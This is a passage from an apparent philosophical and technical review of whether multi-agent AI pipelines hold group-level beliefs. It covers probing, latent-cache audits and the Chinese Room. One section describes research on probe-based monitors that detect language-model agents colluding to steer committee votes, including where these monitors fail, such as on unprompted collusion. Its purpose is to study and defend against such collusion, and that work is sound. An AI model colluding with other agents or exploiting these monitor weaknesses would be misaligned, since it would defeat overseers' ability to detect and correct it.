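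The parcel pipeline is a harder case for Rupert. All three versions send lithium parcels by road, and the statement that the pipeline treats them as restricted explains all three, while a component-level explanation has to be different for each. Shea makes a similar point about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many routes. Attributing a goal and a spatial map to the squirrel gives a single explanation for all the routes, while a physiological explanation would be different for each.

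The three versions are only loosely unified, though, because they behave differently as soon as something changes. If the aviation authority lifts the ban, the firm can tell the checker, and parcels with batteries will fly from that day on. The pipeline with the switch won't change until someone rewires it. A squirrel with a map adapts as the checker does, taking a new route when a branch breaks. The whole-level description of the pipelines predicts well only while the rule and the wording of the invoices stay the same, and under those conditions a description in terms of switches would predict equally well.

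Rupert also ties cognition to a cognitive architecture, a relatively persistent, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. The overview chapter *Group cognition* reports a related objection that supposed cases of group cognition are often intermittent and short-lived. AI systems vary greatly in how long they persist. The parcel pipeline might run unchanged for years, while a team of agents that a model assembles to answer one question may exist for only a minute.

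The most direct reply to Rupert is *Group minds and explanatory simplicity* (Sprevak and Statham, 2015). It grants for the sake of argument that we can explain the same behaviour either with group beliefs or by mentioning only individuals, and asks whether the second explanation is really simpler. If simplicity means positing fewer kinds of thing, the two are equally simple, because a group belief is another instance of a kind we already accept. They are also equally simple if it means positing fewer instances of each kind, because individuals already have an unlimited number of beliefs. Someone who believes that her house has six rooms also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on. If simplicity means elegance, the group explanation may be simpler, because it can replace a long description of an employee looking something up on a hard drive with a short one of the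 company's long-term memory.

The argument about numbers would equally support a theory that gave endless beliefs to staplers, since by the same reasoning it would be no less economical than one that gave them only to people. Theories with and without group beliefs tie on the number of kinds only if group beliefs are the same kind of thing as individual beliefs, which Rupert's later paper disputes. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, and "belief" might likewise cover two different sorts of state. Firms will probably not meet a definition of belief detailed enough to explain human behaviour, and a definition loosened to include them may not explain much. For AI, both a component and a pipeline could satisfy the definition given by Yetman's four conditions, but Rupert could fairly ask what it explains about the pipeline that the components do not.

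The better reply is that describing the whole pipeline as thinking something is more elegant, which will appeal to anyone who maintains a large one. Rupert can accept these convenient sentences and even call them true. He points out that in 2000 it was true, or nearly so, that the average American family had 3.14 members, although no family did. Similarly, "the pipeline thinks this parcel may not fly" may be true only because of the states of the pipeline's components and the way they are connected.

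### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument about what a whole can have that its parts lack. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules in English. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Since the man doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The systems reply is that the man is only one part, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese.

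The reply is right that a whole doesn't necessarily lack something because one of its parts lacks it. The parcel pipeline reads invoices and writes shipping instructions, though no single component does both. But this gives no reason to think that the room understands anything. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

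Moving all the information in a pipeline into one component can change what the system represents. If the firm puts the reader's finding and the checker's rule into one model's context, that model has both premises and may draw the conclusion, even if nothing in the original pipeline did. So testing the merged system would not settle what the separate components represented together.

Yetman describes the man in the Chinese room as using a look-up table, a list that pairs each input with an output. If so, the whole room represents no more about the conversation than the man does, because a table retrieves answers without processing anything that stands for their subject matter. A room that kept notes on the conversation and consulted them would have states that could count as representations.

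### Beliefs that the parts and the whole do not share

Every part of a system can have a belief that the system as a whole lacks. Suppose all three components read the invoice, and each has an internal state that registers the lithium batteries. But the form they pass along has fields only for weight and destination, and the loading system acts only on the form, so the parcel goes on the plane. In Yetman's terms, the pipeline contains the information in three places but can't exploit it. Human teams do something similar when everyone privately expects a project to fail, but nobody says so and the work goes on.

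The reverse can also happen. With one more condition, the rule could bar a parcel from flying if its batteries are lithium, exceed the size limit and lie loose in the box. If each of the three checking agents rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, every claim passes by two votes to one. A pipeline that votes on the claims separately then sends the parcel by road, although all three agents think it may fly.

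If one component counts the votes and concludes that the parcel is not allowed to fly, then that component has the belief, and Rupert's explanation is sufficient. But the firm could replace that component with a conveyor belt that carries parcels past three chutes to the plane, each of which closes when a majority accepts one of the three claims. If all three chutes are closed, the parcel goes to the truck. Only the three closed chutes together show that the parcel is restricted. Rupert would say, correctly, that the votes and the chutes explain where the parcel went. Who or what believes that it is not allowed to fly is then partly a question about how to attribute beliefs, but the state that keeps it off the plane is not the state of any one part.

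## Decoding what is in the messages and states

A state must at least carry information about a thing to represent it, and the usual way to look for that information is to train a probe. To learn whether the reader's hidden states register lithium batteries, an engineer could take a thousand invoices, label each one by whether the parcel contains such batteries, run the reader on all of them, and save the hidden state h from one layer at the last token. A linear probe consists of a list of weights w and a constant b, which the engineer adjusts until

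P(lithium | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is as close as possible to 1 for the parcels with lithium batteries and to 0 for the rest. The reader itself stays unchanged. The weights pick out a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction each state lies. What counts is its score on invoices that played no part in the fitting.

A probe can score well without detecting what it is meant to detect. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones and guarded against this problem in several ways. They used equal numbers of both kinds of agent, since otherwise a probe can do well by always giving the more common answer. Their scenarios came from 17 domains, such as medicine and finance, and they tested each probe on a domain left out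 of its training, which exposes a probe that has only learned the vocabulary of one domain. They also trained a probe to distinguish two randomly chosen sets of honest agents. It scored near chance, as it should when the sets have no systematic difference.

A probe can also fail when the information is there. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives Othello-GPT as an example. The original probes were nonlinear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later recovered the board with linear probes, but only when they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. An engineer whose probe finds nothing may have chosen the wrong variable.

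Success has its own limit, which is that it shows the information is present and leaves open whether anything uses it. Suppose the checker receives the reader's vector h and begins by multiplying it by a matrix W. Let d be the probe's direction, and suppose that Wd = 0. Then for any number c,

W(h + c·d) = Wh

The engineer could add enough of d to the message to switch the probe's answer from "no lithium" to "lithium" without changing what the checker does. The probe can still be perfectly accurate on ordinary messages.

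The problem is worst when the message is a whole KV cache. A good probe could probably read the addressee's postcode from the cache even if the checker never attends to it. To show that the receiver uses the information, researchers have to change the message and see whether the receiver behaves differently. van Duijn and colleagues make a similar distinction for world models. A model has a world model in the weak sense if a probe can decode the state of the world from its activations. The strong sense also requires that the representation be coherent, affect the model's behaviour and carry over to new situations.

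### Four agents that pass hidden states

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, applied decoding to a system of four agents that transfer hidden states directly. The agents worked on mathematical reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and code generation. A linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden states, and the agent each state came from could also be decoded with near-perfect accuracy. Most of the representation space was effectively unused. Information about whether the answer would be correct was strongest in the middle layers, but it was just as strong in single-agent baselines. The agents' states were highly redundant with one another.

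A probe should be able to identify the task, since a request for a Python function and a question about chemistry differ in almost every word. Roles are almost as easy to identify if each agent's prompt describes its role, as in LatentMAS, because a probe could tell the reader's states from the checker's just from traces of their instructions. These results show that the messages carry information, but each agent got that information from its own prompt.

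Zou and colleagues' claim that one latent step can carry the information in up to 471 written tokens depends on how much of the space the agents use. The figure is proportional to the number of dimensions that carry independent features, so if the agents used only a tenth of the dimensions, it would fall to about 47.

The finding about correctness bears most directly on whether the team represents anything as a whole. Predicting a team's success from the last agent's states does not by itself show that the team has a collective sense of how well it is doing, because a single model's states already differ between questions that are easy for it and questions that are hard. For example, a probe on the last of four agents might predict with 75% accuracy whether the team will get a question right. If a probe on one copy of the model, working alone on the same questions, also reaches 75%, the difference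 between easy and hard questions is enough to produce the score, and the other three agents have added nothing that the probe can detect.

This is why the single-agent baseline is decisive. A pipeline of language models contains language models, so whatever one of them represents on its own will turn up when somebody probes the pipeline. No score on the pipeline, however high, is evidence for a whole-level state until we know how much of it a single component would give. The quantity that matters is the difference

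gain = accuracy(pipeline) − accuracy(one model alone)

and in the four-agent study it was about zero for correctness. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* accordingly attributes the signal to the base model instead of to collaboration.

The baseline has to be fair. If the single model gets fewer latent steps than the four agents combined, a gain could come from the extra computation. If the probe reads all four agents' states at once, the right comparison is probably four separate runs of one model, because four noisy readings of the same thing are better than one. Either mistake would make the pipeline look better than it is, so neither can explain a gain of zero.

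A gain of zero doesn't rule out a whole-level state. Two probes with the same accuracy may succeed on different questions, and a linear probe misses information that lies only in how several agents' states combine. Redundancy limits how much of this information there can be but doesn't exclude it. Without a gain over the baseline, however, the probing result gives no reason to think that a whole-level state exists.

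*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports an ablation in which removing the transfer between agents left accuracy on mathematics and science about the same or better. On code, latent collaboration beat a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did much better still. If a probe finds a gain, I would therefore expect it to be on code.

### Coalitions in a graph of hidden states

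Some studies look for a property that only a group can have, such as being divided into teams. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, propose a way to find such divisions from hidden states. For each pair of agents i and j they estimate the mutual information M_ij, which is Yetman's measure of information applied to the two agents' states. They treat these numbers as the strengths of links in a network and look for the weakest place to cut it in two. The cost of splitting the agents into sets A and B is

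Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the total strength of the links between A and B, and vol(A) adds up the strengths of all links of each agent in A. Dividing by the volumes discourages splits that cut off just one poorly connected agent.

Suppose four agents form two pairs, with links of strength 1 within each pair and 0.1 between agents in different pairs. Separating the pairs gives a penalty of about 0.33, while a split that breaks up both pairs gives about 1.83. Trying every split becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, so the method approximates the best split using an eigenvector of a matrix derived from M. Agents with positive entries go on one side and agents with negative entries on the other. The method can then divide each side again.

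Berg and colleagues tested this on twelve small networks trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the networks into three groups of four, split each group into two pairs, and rewarded each network for choosing the same action as its group and its partner. The first cut separated one group cleanly from the other two in four of five runs, and further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards fell and then recovered, but the mutual information shifted to match the new groups in all five runs.

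A control experiment by Berg and colleagues shows that these results need careful interpretation. They trained twelve agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed functions. Agents with the same function agreed 98.4% of the time, and clustering the agents by behaviour produced three perfect groups, although they had never interacted. When each agent received its own random inputs, the hidden states showed no groups, with links within the supposed coalitions only 1.01 times as strong as links across them. When all the agents received the same inputs, the groups reappeared.

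The agents in the main experiment had shared inputs too. Every member of a group received the same group target, and both members of a pair received the same pair target. Each target was one of four. If the targets were equally likely, agents that only registered their targets would share 2 bits of information with others in their group, 4 bits with their partner, and none with agents in other groups, without having learned anything about each other. The method found this pattern. Training may have added something, which could be tested by running the method on untrained networks with the same targets. Berg and colleagues warn that mutual information can come from common input, and they call their measure observer-relative.

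Even if the coalitions are real, the group may not represent them. The growth rings of two trees in the same valley match because the trees had the same weather, and a scientist can use the match to work out that they grew near each other. But neither tree represents the valley, and neither does the pair. Similarly, the matrix M is in the researchers' computer, and no agent reads it or acts on it. The measure also compares agents two at a time, so it could miss information that exists only in three or more agents together.

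In the other half of the study, Berg and colleagues gave a single language model, Qwen3-0.6B, short descriptions of how Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave work together, and treated the hidden states at the four names as the four agents. When the text described two teams, the method recovered them in all five sets of 200 prompts, compared with one of five when the text described a single united team. The split followed the team labels when they conflicted with the described interactions, and followed the interactions when there were no labels. This is decent evidence that a model's hidden states carry information about teams described in its input, which is a claim about one component rather than a group. The four names are positions in one text, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't form a group that could represent anything.

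### Probes for collusion

Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, does have separate agents. Four copies of a model form a committee that discusses a choice between two options and then votes. In half the runs, some of the agents have instructions to steer the vote towards a particular option. The monitor takes hidden states from the middle layers at the end of each agent's public statements, and the probe gives agent j a score

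s_j = z_j · d

where z_j is the agent's standardised hidden state and d is the direction that best separated colluders from honest agents in training.

The monitor then has to turn four scores into one verdict on the committee. Rose and colleagues compare five methods. One takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0 would give 1.9. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' hidden states are. The results below are for six kinds of scenario, such as code review and news editing, that differ from the training scenarios. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion ranks above a randomly chosen run without it, so 0.5 is chance.

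| Model | Highest score | Top two minus bottom two | Similarity of states | Best of all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For the three larger models, the single most suspicious agent reveals collusion nearly as well as the best method does using all four agents. The similarity between the agents' states is the measure closest to a property of the group, and it is the least informative of the three measures for those models. GPT-OSS-20B is the exception, but its figures cover only three of the six kinds of scenario, because the others produced no usable runs with collusion. In a separate blackjack task, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00.

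These scores are less impressive if the probes are used to raise alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusion in the six new kinds of scenario. The probes also did poorly on collusion that nobody had asked for. In a set of 480 rounds in which two agents sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it, three of the five methods did no better than chance and the best reached 0.73. The probes may therefore respond partly to the instruction to collude, which only the colluders have in their context.

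Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring at least two agents that communicate and then act harmfully. A single agent can still represent collusion, since a colluder instructed to work with a partner has enough information to form a state about the plan. The probe presumably detects something like this state in each colluder separately. The monitor then compares the scores, and the agents never see the comparison. The conclusion that the committee is colluding is therefore the observer's inference from what individual members represent.

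### One model that tracks several agents

The reverse arrangement is a single model that represents a group. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the behaviour of several interacting agents. The agents were simple machines with a few internal states. The transformers received only the agents' actions, not their internal states.

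An ideal predictor in this position would keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far:

η_t(r) = P(R_t = r | all actions before time t)

Suppose a checker is using an old, current or draft rule book, and an observer sees only its decisions. The observer's belief state might be 20% old, 70% current and 10% draft, and each new decision would shift it. Two numbers are enough to store it, because the three probabilities must add up to 100%.

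Two such checkers have nine possible combinations of rule books, so a *joint* belief needs 9 − 1 = 8 numbers. A *factored* belief keeps a separate distribution for each checker and needs only 2 + 2 = 4. The difference grows quickly with the number of agents. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments, each agent has three internal states and three possible actions, which makes nine combinations per agent. For N agents, the joint belief then has 9^N − 1 dimensions and the factored belief has 8N. With five agents, the joint belief has 59,048 dimensions and the factored belief has 40.

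Factoring loses no information as long as the beliefs about the agents are independent. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if these beliefs start out independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees everything that passes between the agents, because the agents can influence each other only through actions the observer already knows about.

The transformers made use of this. With two agents, linear probes recovered the belief about each one almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. With three, four and five agents, a joint belief would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components to account for 95% of its variation, roughly 2.5 to 11 times as many as the transformers' internal states needed. Counting components this way can miss features that a network stores in overlapping directions, as Ehrlich and colleagues note, and the same caution may apply to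 the unused space in the four-agent system. But they also replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, which moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief, though not every process they tried was as easy to steer.

A joint belief that doesn't reduce to beliefs about the parts can arise simply because the observer can't see some of the handoffs. If an observer knows only that exactly one of two checkers has the old rule book, each has a 50% chance of having it. A factored belief would put the chance that both have it at 25%, but the true chance is zero, which only a joint belief can express. In Ehrlich and colleagues' example, an observer who saw everything needed 8 dimensions, while one who saw only one agent's actions needed about 22. Transformers trained on the partial record also used more components, 27 on average compared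 with 16 on the full record.

A factored belief also does not prove that several agents exist. Ehrlich and colleagues show that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents responding to each other. This description saves dimensions for only some processes.

The evidence that these transformers represent a group includes both decoding and a test of use, which makes it stronger than any evidence in the earlier cases that a group represents something. But the representation is all inside one component. Pretrained language models show some sign of the same ability. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues gave two 7-billion-parameter models stories in which a character has a false belief. Linear probes could decode the character's belief separately from the true state of affairs, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models'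 answers.

### How little has been measured

van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence on the cognition of language models into three levels. Behavioural evidence concerns what a system does, representational evidence what a probe can decode from it, and mechanistic evidence what changes when someone intervenes on its internal states. In their table, the representational and mechanistic columns are almost empty for agentic systems. Their term covers a single model with tools and a memory as well as several models together, so for chains of models there is even less. They know of no test of whether acting in the world and getting feedback changes what a model represents about the meanings of words.

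They do suggest that an agent could keep an explicit map in a file and consult it when needed. The world model would then be part of the system rather than the model, and anyone could inspect it, which would make decoding much easier. But the file would be one more part that holds the whole map by itself, like the booklet in the cockpit.

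## Replacing messages to see what the receiver uses

A probe can find "lithium" in the reader's message even if the checker ignores it. Researchers who trained agents to invent their own signals faced this problem years before anyone passed caches between language models. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. The reader meets this condition if "lithium" appears in its messages mainly when the parcel contains lithium. An agent shows *positive listening* if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than a blank message (a vector of zeros) would. In the pipeline, this means that a different message would have changed the checker's decision.

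Agents can learn to signal even when nobody is listening and they gain nothing from it. Lowe and colleagues showed this with two small networks playing games in which each chose an action and received a payoff from a table that changed every round. Before acting, the networks exchanged symbols, which had no direct effect on the payoffs. The mutual information between a sender's symbols and its next action was 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 in games with two, four and eight actions, compared with almost zero for random symbols. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent. The mutual information between the original symbols and the sender's next action was still 0.20, 0.49 and 0.60, although those symbols could no longer influence the other agent.

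The cause was that each network computed its action and its message from the same internal features. Training pushed apart the features of situations that called for different actions, so even a message layer that had never been trained gave different symbols for different actions. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for acting and signalling, the mutual information fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. The receivers also had little use for the symbols, because they could see both players' payoffs and work out what the other player was likely to do.

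Lowe and colleagues tested whether the receiver was listening by giving it every possible message in turn and measuring how far its choice of action depended on the message. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, the message made practically no difference. They advise against blanking the channel of a trained system, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages never contained anything useful. Averaging over many games can instead hide a receiver's real use of messages. A receiver that always chooses the best reply to an honest message may take each action half the time whatever the message was, so the average shows no connection between message and action even though the receiver relied on the message in every game.

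### Gains that need no message

Lowe and colleagues accept one piece of indirect evidence. If agents trained with a channel earn more reward than agents trained without one, they must be using the channel. This inference is reasonable in their games, where the channel adds only one symbol. A handoff between language models usually comes with more prompts, context and computation, any of which could improve the answers.

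*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these extras contribute by building up LatentMAS one ingredient at a time. In LatentMAS, each agent adds latent thoughts to a cache and only the last agent writes text. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, with 20 latent thoughts per agent.

| What the last agent gets | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 77.06 | 79.14 |
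| The question and its role prompt | 76.51 | 79.05 |
| The same, plus the other agents' prompts | 79.16 | 81.64 |
| The same, plus latent thoughts (full LatentMAS) | 72.92 | 64.20 |
| The prompts plus text messages | 80.56 | 82.99 |

The other agents' prompts raised accuracy by about two points before any agent had produced a message. A gain like this needs neither signalling nor listening, because there is no message. On GSM8K, a single model scored 87.8%, the 4-billion-parameter LatentMAS 90.1%, and the prompts alone 90.7%, so LatentMAS's gain over the single model need not come from communication. The comparison used only one random seed, and more than half of the prompts' average gain comes from a single set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the larger model's steep fall in the fourth row comes from LatentMAS's alignment matrix rather than from sending a cache in itself.

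A receiver can respond to a message without using its content. By Lowe and colleagues' definition, the checker counts as listening if having any cache at all makes it answer more carefully, even though it might make the same decision with the cache from yesterday's parcel.

### A cache from the wrong example

The remedy is to give the receiver yesterday's cache and see what happens. In a *mismatched-message control*, the receiver gets a well-formed message that the sender produced for a different example. Cheng and colleagues applied this control to LatentMAS by running the sender on batches of 20 examples and then shuffling the caches so that none stayed with its own question. The receivers got exactly the same caches as before, so any difference in accuracy had to come from which cache went with which question. Cheng and colleagues call this difference the pairing effect:

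pairing effect = accuracy(true cache) − accuracy(mismatched cache)

They also tried a zeroed cache of the same size and a random cache of noise with the same mean and spread as the real one at each layer. Another control, the answer-irrelevant cache, came from a sender that had read facts that had the right format but could not determine the answer. To check that the receiver could do the task, they put the facts in its own prompt.

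In one set of tests, only the sender was given the facts, which were four statements linking made-up names to made-up words. One was that invyqqz keeps the signal word zevrlel. The receiver was given one of the words and had to pick the matching name from four. The strings were new for each example, so the receiver could not have learned the answer in training. With the true cache, Qwen3-8B got all 500 examples right in each of three runs. With an answer-irrelevant cache, it scored between 23.4% and 25.2%, about the same as guessing. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 scored at least 99.6% with the true cache, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 84 to 86%. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the facts as short paragraphs, Qwen3-8B scored 100% with the true cache and at most 6.6% with any of the substitutes.

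This is strong evidence that the content reaches the receiver and that the receiver uses it. With mismatched caches, Qwen3-8B scored about 11%, well below chance, because about 64% of its answers were the letter that was correct for the other example. With an answer-irrelevant cache, 21 to 23% of answers matched that letter.

The mismatched caches seem to meet Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. If the checker receives the reader's cache for a box of lithium batteries along with a box of pencils, and keeps the pencils off the plane, the content of the cache explains the mistake. But the sender in these tests processed the question as well as the facts, so its cache also contained the other example's question. A receiver that answered that question correctly would give the same answer letter. In that case, the cache was right about the example it came from,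 and the mistake was pairing it with a different example.

An experiment can distinguish these by changing one fact and leaving the question the same. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports one with diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. The sender compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver takes in while working on its own answer. In a task that split chains of lookup facts between two agents, a small model called Tiny-A2D scored 8.6% with no message, 72.9% with the matching message and 9.3% with a mismatched one. When the researchers changed one fact on the sender's side, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9%.

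Here the receiver was still answering its own question. If the new fact is false, the message misinforms the receiver about that question, and the receiver makes the error we would expect from the false content. This is a very clear case of a latent message being wrong, though it depends on training. Gazzaev and colleagues kept the language models frozen but trained the parts that write and read the vectors, partly by rewarding them for telling matched messages from mismatched ones. On a teleosemantic theory, this training gives the vectors, like Interlat's, a better claim than LatentMAS's caches to count as messages.

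A simpler explanation of the LatentMAS result is that the receiver was in effect reading the sender's documents rather than its "latent thoughts." The cache contains keys and values for everything in the sender's prompt, including the registry of names and words. Cheng and colleagues tested a version that discards the prompt's part of the cache and passes on only the newest latent thoughts. Accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both true and mismatched caches. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove where the facts were, because only about 19% of the outputs contained a usable answer, so the version had other problems too. If the reader passes the checker its cache of the invoice, the checker may look up the batteries there and use nothing the reader concluded about them.

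### When the receiver could answer alone

On an ordinary benchmark, the receiver sees the whole question. Cheng and colleagues repeated the replacements on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MedQA (questions from medical exams), with 500 questions and five runs for each condition. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K with either the true cache or a mismatched one. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 96.60% with the true cache and slightly higher, 96.96%, with a mismatched one.

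A statistically insignificant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any effect larger than a margin fixed in advance. They chose 2.8 percentage points because Zou and colleagues reported that LatentMAS gained an average of 2.8% over text. In all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, the pairing effect was within that margin. Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a clear advantage for the true cache, of 1.52 points. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no advantage, but its results varied too much to establish that any effect was within the margin.

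Cheng and colleagues ruled out some mundane explanations. The contents of the caches did affect the receivers, since random noise brought the Qwen3 models' accuracy close to zero. The mismatched caches also didn't supply the right answers, since only 7 of 500 on GSM8K came from a problem with the same answer. However, the margin is rather wide. Zou and colleagues list gains over text that average about 1.5 points for Qwen3 models in the chain form, and only four of the seven combinations fit within a margin of 1.5. The audit also compares caches with other caches, so even if the pairing effect is zero, LatentMAS could still beat text for some other reason, such as the extra computation.

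MedQA shows how misleading a zeroed cache can be. Zeroing the cache cost Qwen3-8B 14.7 points, and a researcher who stopped there would probably conclude that the agents were exchanging medical insights. Replacing it with a mismatched cache cost 0.4 points. Cheng and colleagues also ran the receiver with no cache at all, which separates the loss into three parts:

| Cache | Accuracy on MedQA | Gain over the row above |
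|---|---|---|
| Zeroed | 60.5% | |
| None | 64.2% | 3.7 |
| Mismatched | 74.8% | 10.6 |
| True | 75.2% | 0.4 |

The zeros did some damage, as Lowe and colleagues had warned. Most of the remaining difference came from having a real cache, even one about another question. Without a cache, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 when it had the true cache. These outputs counted as wrong. Among readable answers, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and about 76% with one. This comparison may understate the cache's benefit, because the receiver may have failed to finish the hardest questions when it worked alone. Still, the cache seems to have helped mainly by getting the receiver to state an answer.

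A cache also didn't always help. Qwen3-4B answered 95.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly on its own and about 88% with a cache, whether true or mismatched.

The receiver might use a cache only when it has to, which would explain why these results differ from the ones with private facts. Cheng and colleagues tested this within a single task by returning to the made-up names and putting the correct facts in the receiver's prompt as text. The receiver then scored 500 out of 500 in every run, even with a mismatched cache. When the cache was all it had, the same receiver had followed the other example in almost two out of three answers. So whether the checker uses the reader's message may depend on whether it can see the invoice, and a test on one arrangement of the pipeline is weak evidence about another.

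### One test for three systems

Cheng and colleagues also gave the private-facts test to the two other cache systems described earlier, KVComm and Cache-to-Cache. KVComm passes on only some of the sender's layers, here 11 of 36. Cache-to-Cache uses a trained fuser to combine the caches of two different models, here with Qwen2.5-7B as the sender. The receiver was Qwen3-8B in all three cases, and the figures are averages over three runs.

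| System | True cache | Mismatched | Answer-irrelevant | Zeroed | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% | 88.9 points |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 9.0 points |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 0.3 points |

KVComm transmitted some of the facts. Its pairing effect was positive in every run, but only about a tenth the size of LatentMAS's. Shi and colleagues report much stronger results and conclude that KVComm can match or even beat the score they treat as an upper limit. Cheng and colleagues tested KVComm in one configuration and on one kind of task, so their weak result may not apply to KVComm in general.

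With Cache-to-Cache, replacing the fused cache with zeros made a large difference, but whose facts the sender had read made no detectable difference. The pairing effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third. A repetition with the facts written as prose gave the same result, so the registry's odd format is probably not the cause. However, Cache-to-Cache was trained with both models reading the same text, so its fuser was never trained to pass on text that the receiver hadn't seen. Its developers also published very little about this pair of models, and most of their reported gains are for a much smaller receiver. For these reasons, Cheng and colleagues don't claim that those gains are spurious.

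All three receivers needed the facts equally and got a cache they could process, so neither a shared format nor a need for the facts is enough.

### Does a second agent add anything?

A month before that audit, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, published a similar one of LatentMAS. They took over Lowe and colleagues' distinction and divided it more finely, into five measures:

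- Positive signalling is the information that a message carries about the sender, in this case about whether the sender's own answer is correct.
- Positive listening is the change in the receiver's predictions when it gets the message instead of none.
- Causal influence of communication is the change in its predictions when it gets its own example's message instead of one from another example.
- Content-attributable gain is the change in accuracy for that same replacement, so it is the same quantity as Cheng and colleagues' pairing effect.
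- The self-substitution gap is the sender's message compared with one that the receiver generates for itself, by the same procedure and with the same amount of computation.

A message may greatly change the probabilities of the receiver's next word without improving the receiver's answer. Zhang and Emu found several cases of this on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge.

Their most striking result concerns an effect that at first seems too small to bother with. On GSM8K, giving Qwen3-4B the latent message lowered its accuracy by 1.00 point compared with no message. But messages from other problems lowered it by 6.17 points, and having the right message instead of those raised it by 5.17:

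−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

Receiving a cache hurt the model, but the content of the right cache made up most of the loss, so anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that the message had almost no effect. With Qwen3-8B the signs were reversed. Receiving a cache contributed +3.96 and the content of the right cache −2.29, for a total of +1.67. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the smaller model gained 15.00 points, of which 8.33 remained when the message came from another problem.

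Zhang and Emu's samples were small, so their exact figures are uncertain. On GSM8K, they ran 100 problems three times with the smaller model and 60 problems twice with the larger one. On MATH-500, they ran 60 problems with the smaller model and 40 with the larger, once each. Both parts of the −1.00 were statistically distinguishable from zero, but Cheng and colleagues measured a pairing effect of 1.52 points for the same model and benchmark, using 2,500 runs per condition. For the larger model, they found 0.00 where Zhang and Emu had −2.29. The two audits used different problems and settings, so these are not strict replications. They agree on the direction of the effect for the smaller model, and the larger sample gives a better estimate of its size.

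The more original part of the audit replaces the sender's message with one the receiver wrote itself. If the checker does better with the reader's notes on this invoice than with notes on another invoice, the reader's notes are useful, but the checker might have written equally good ones itself. This seems to have happened on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. The sender's message beat messages from other problems by 5.17 points but did 2.00 points worse than the receiver's own, and the 2.00-point difference could be chance. The test has the same purpose as the single-agent baseline for probes.

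On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the sender's message beat the self-generated one by 10 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 20. The gap amounts to four answers on these 40 problems, so it is weak evidence for the value of a second agent. The same data imply that the receiver's own message about the right problem did roughly eight points worse than messages about the wrong problems, which is hard to explain except by chance. Even a reliable gap would measure the value of a second prompt rather than of a second model with its own knowledge, because all the agents in LatentMAS are copies of one model.

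### The alignment matrix and the latent thoughts

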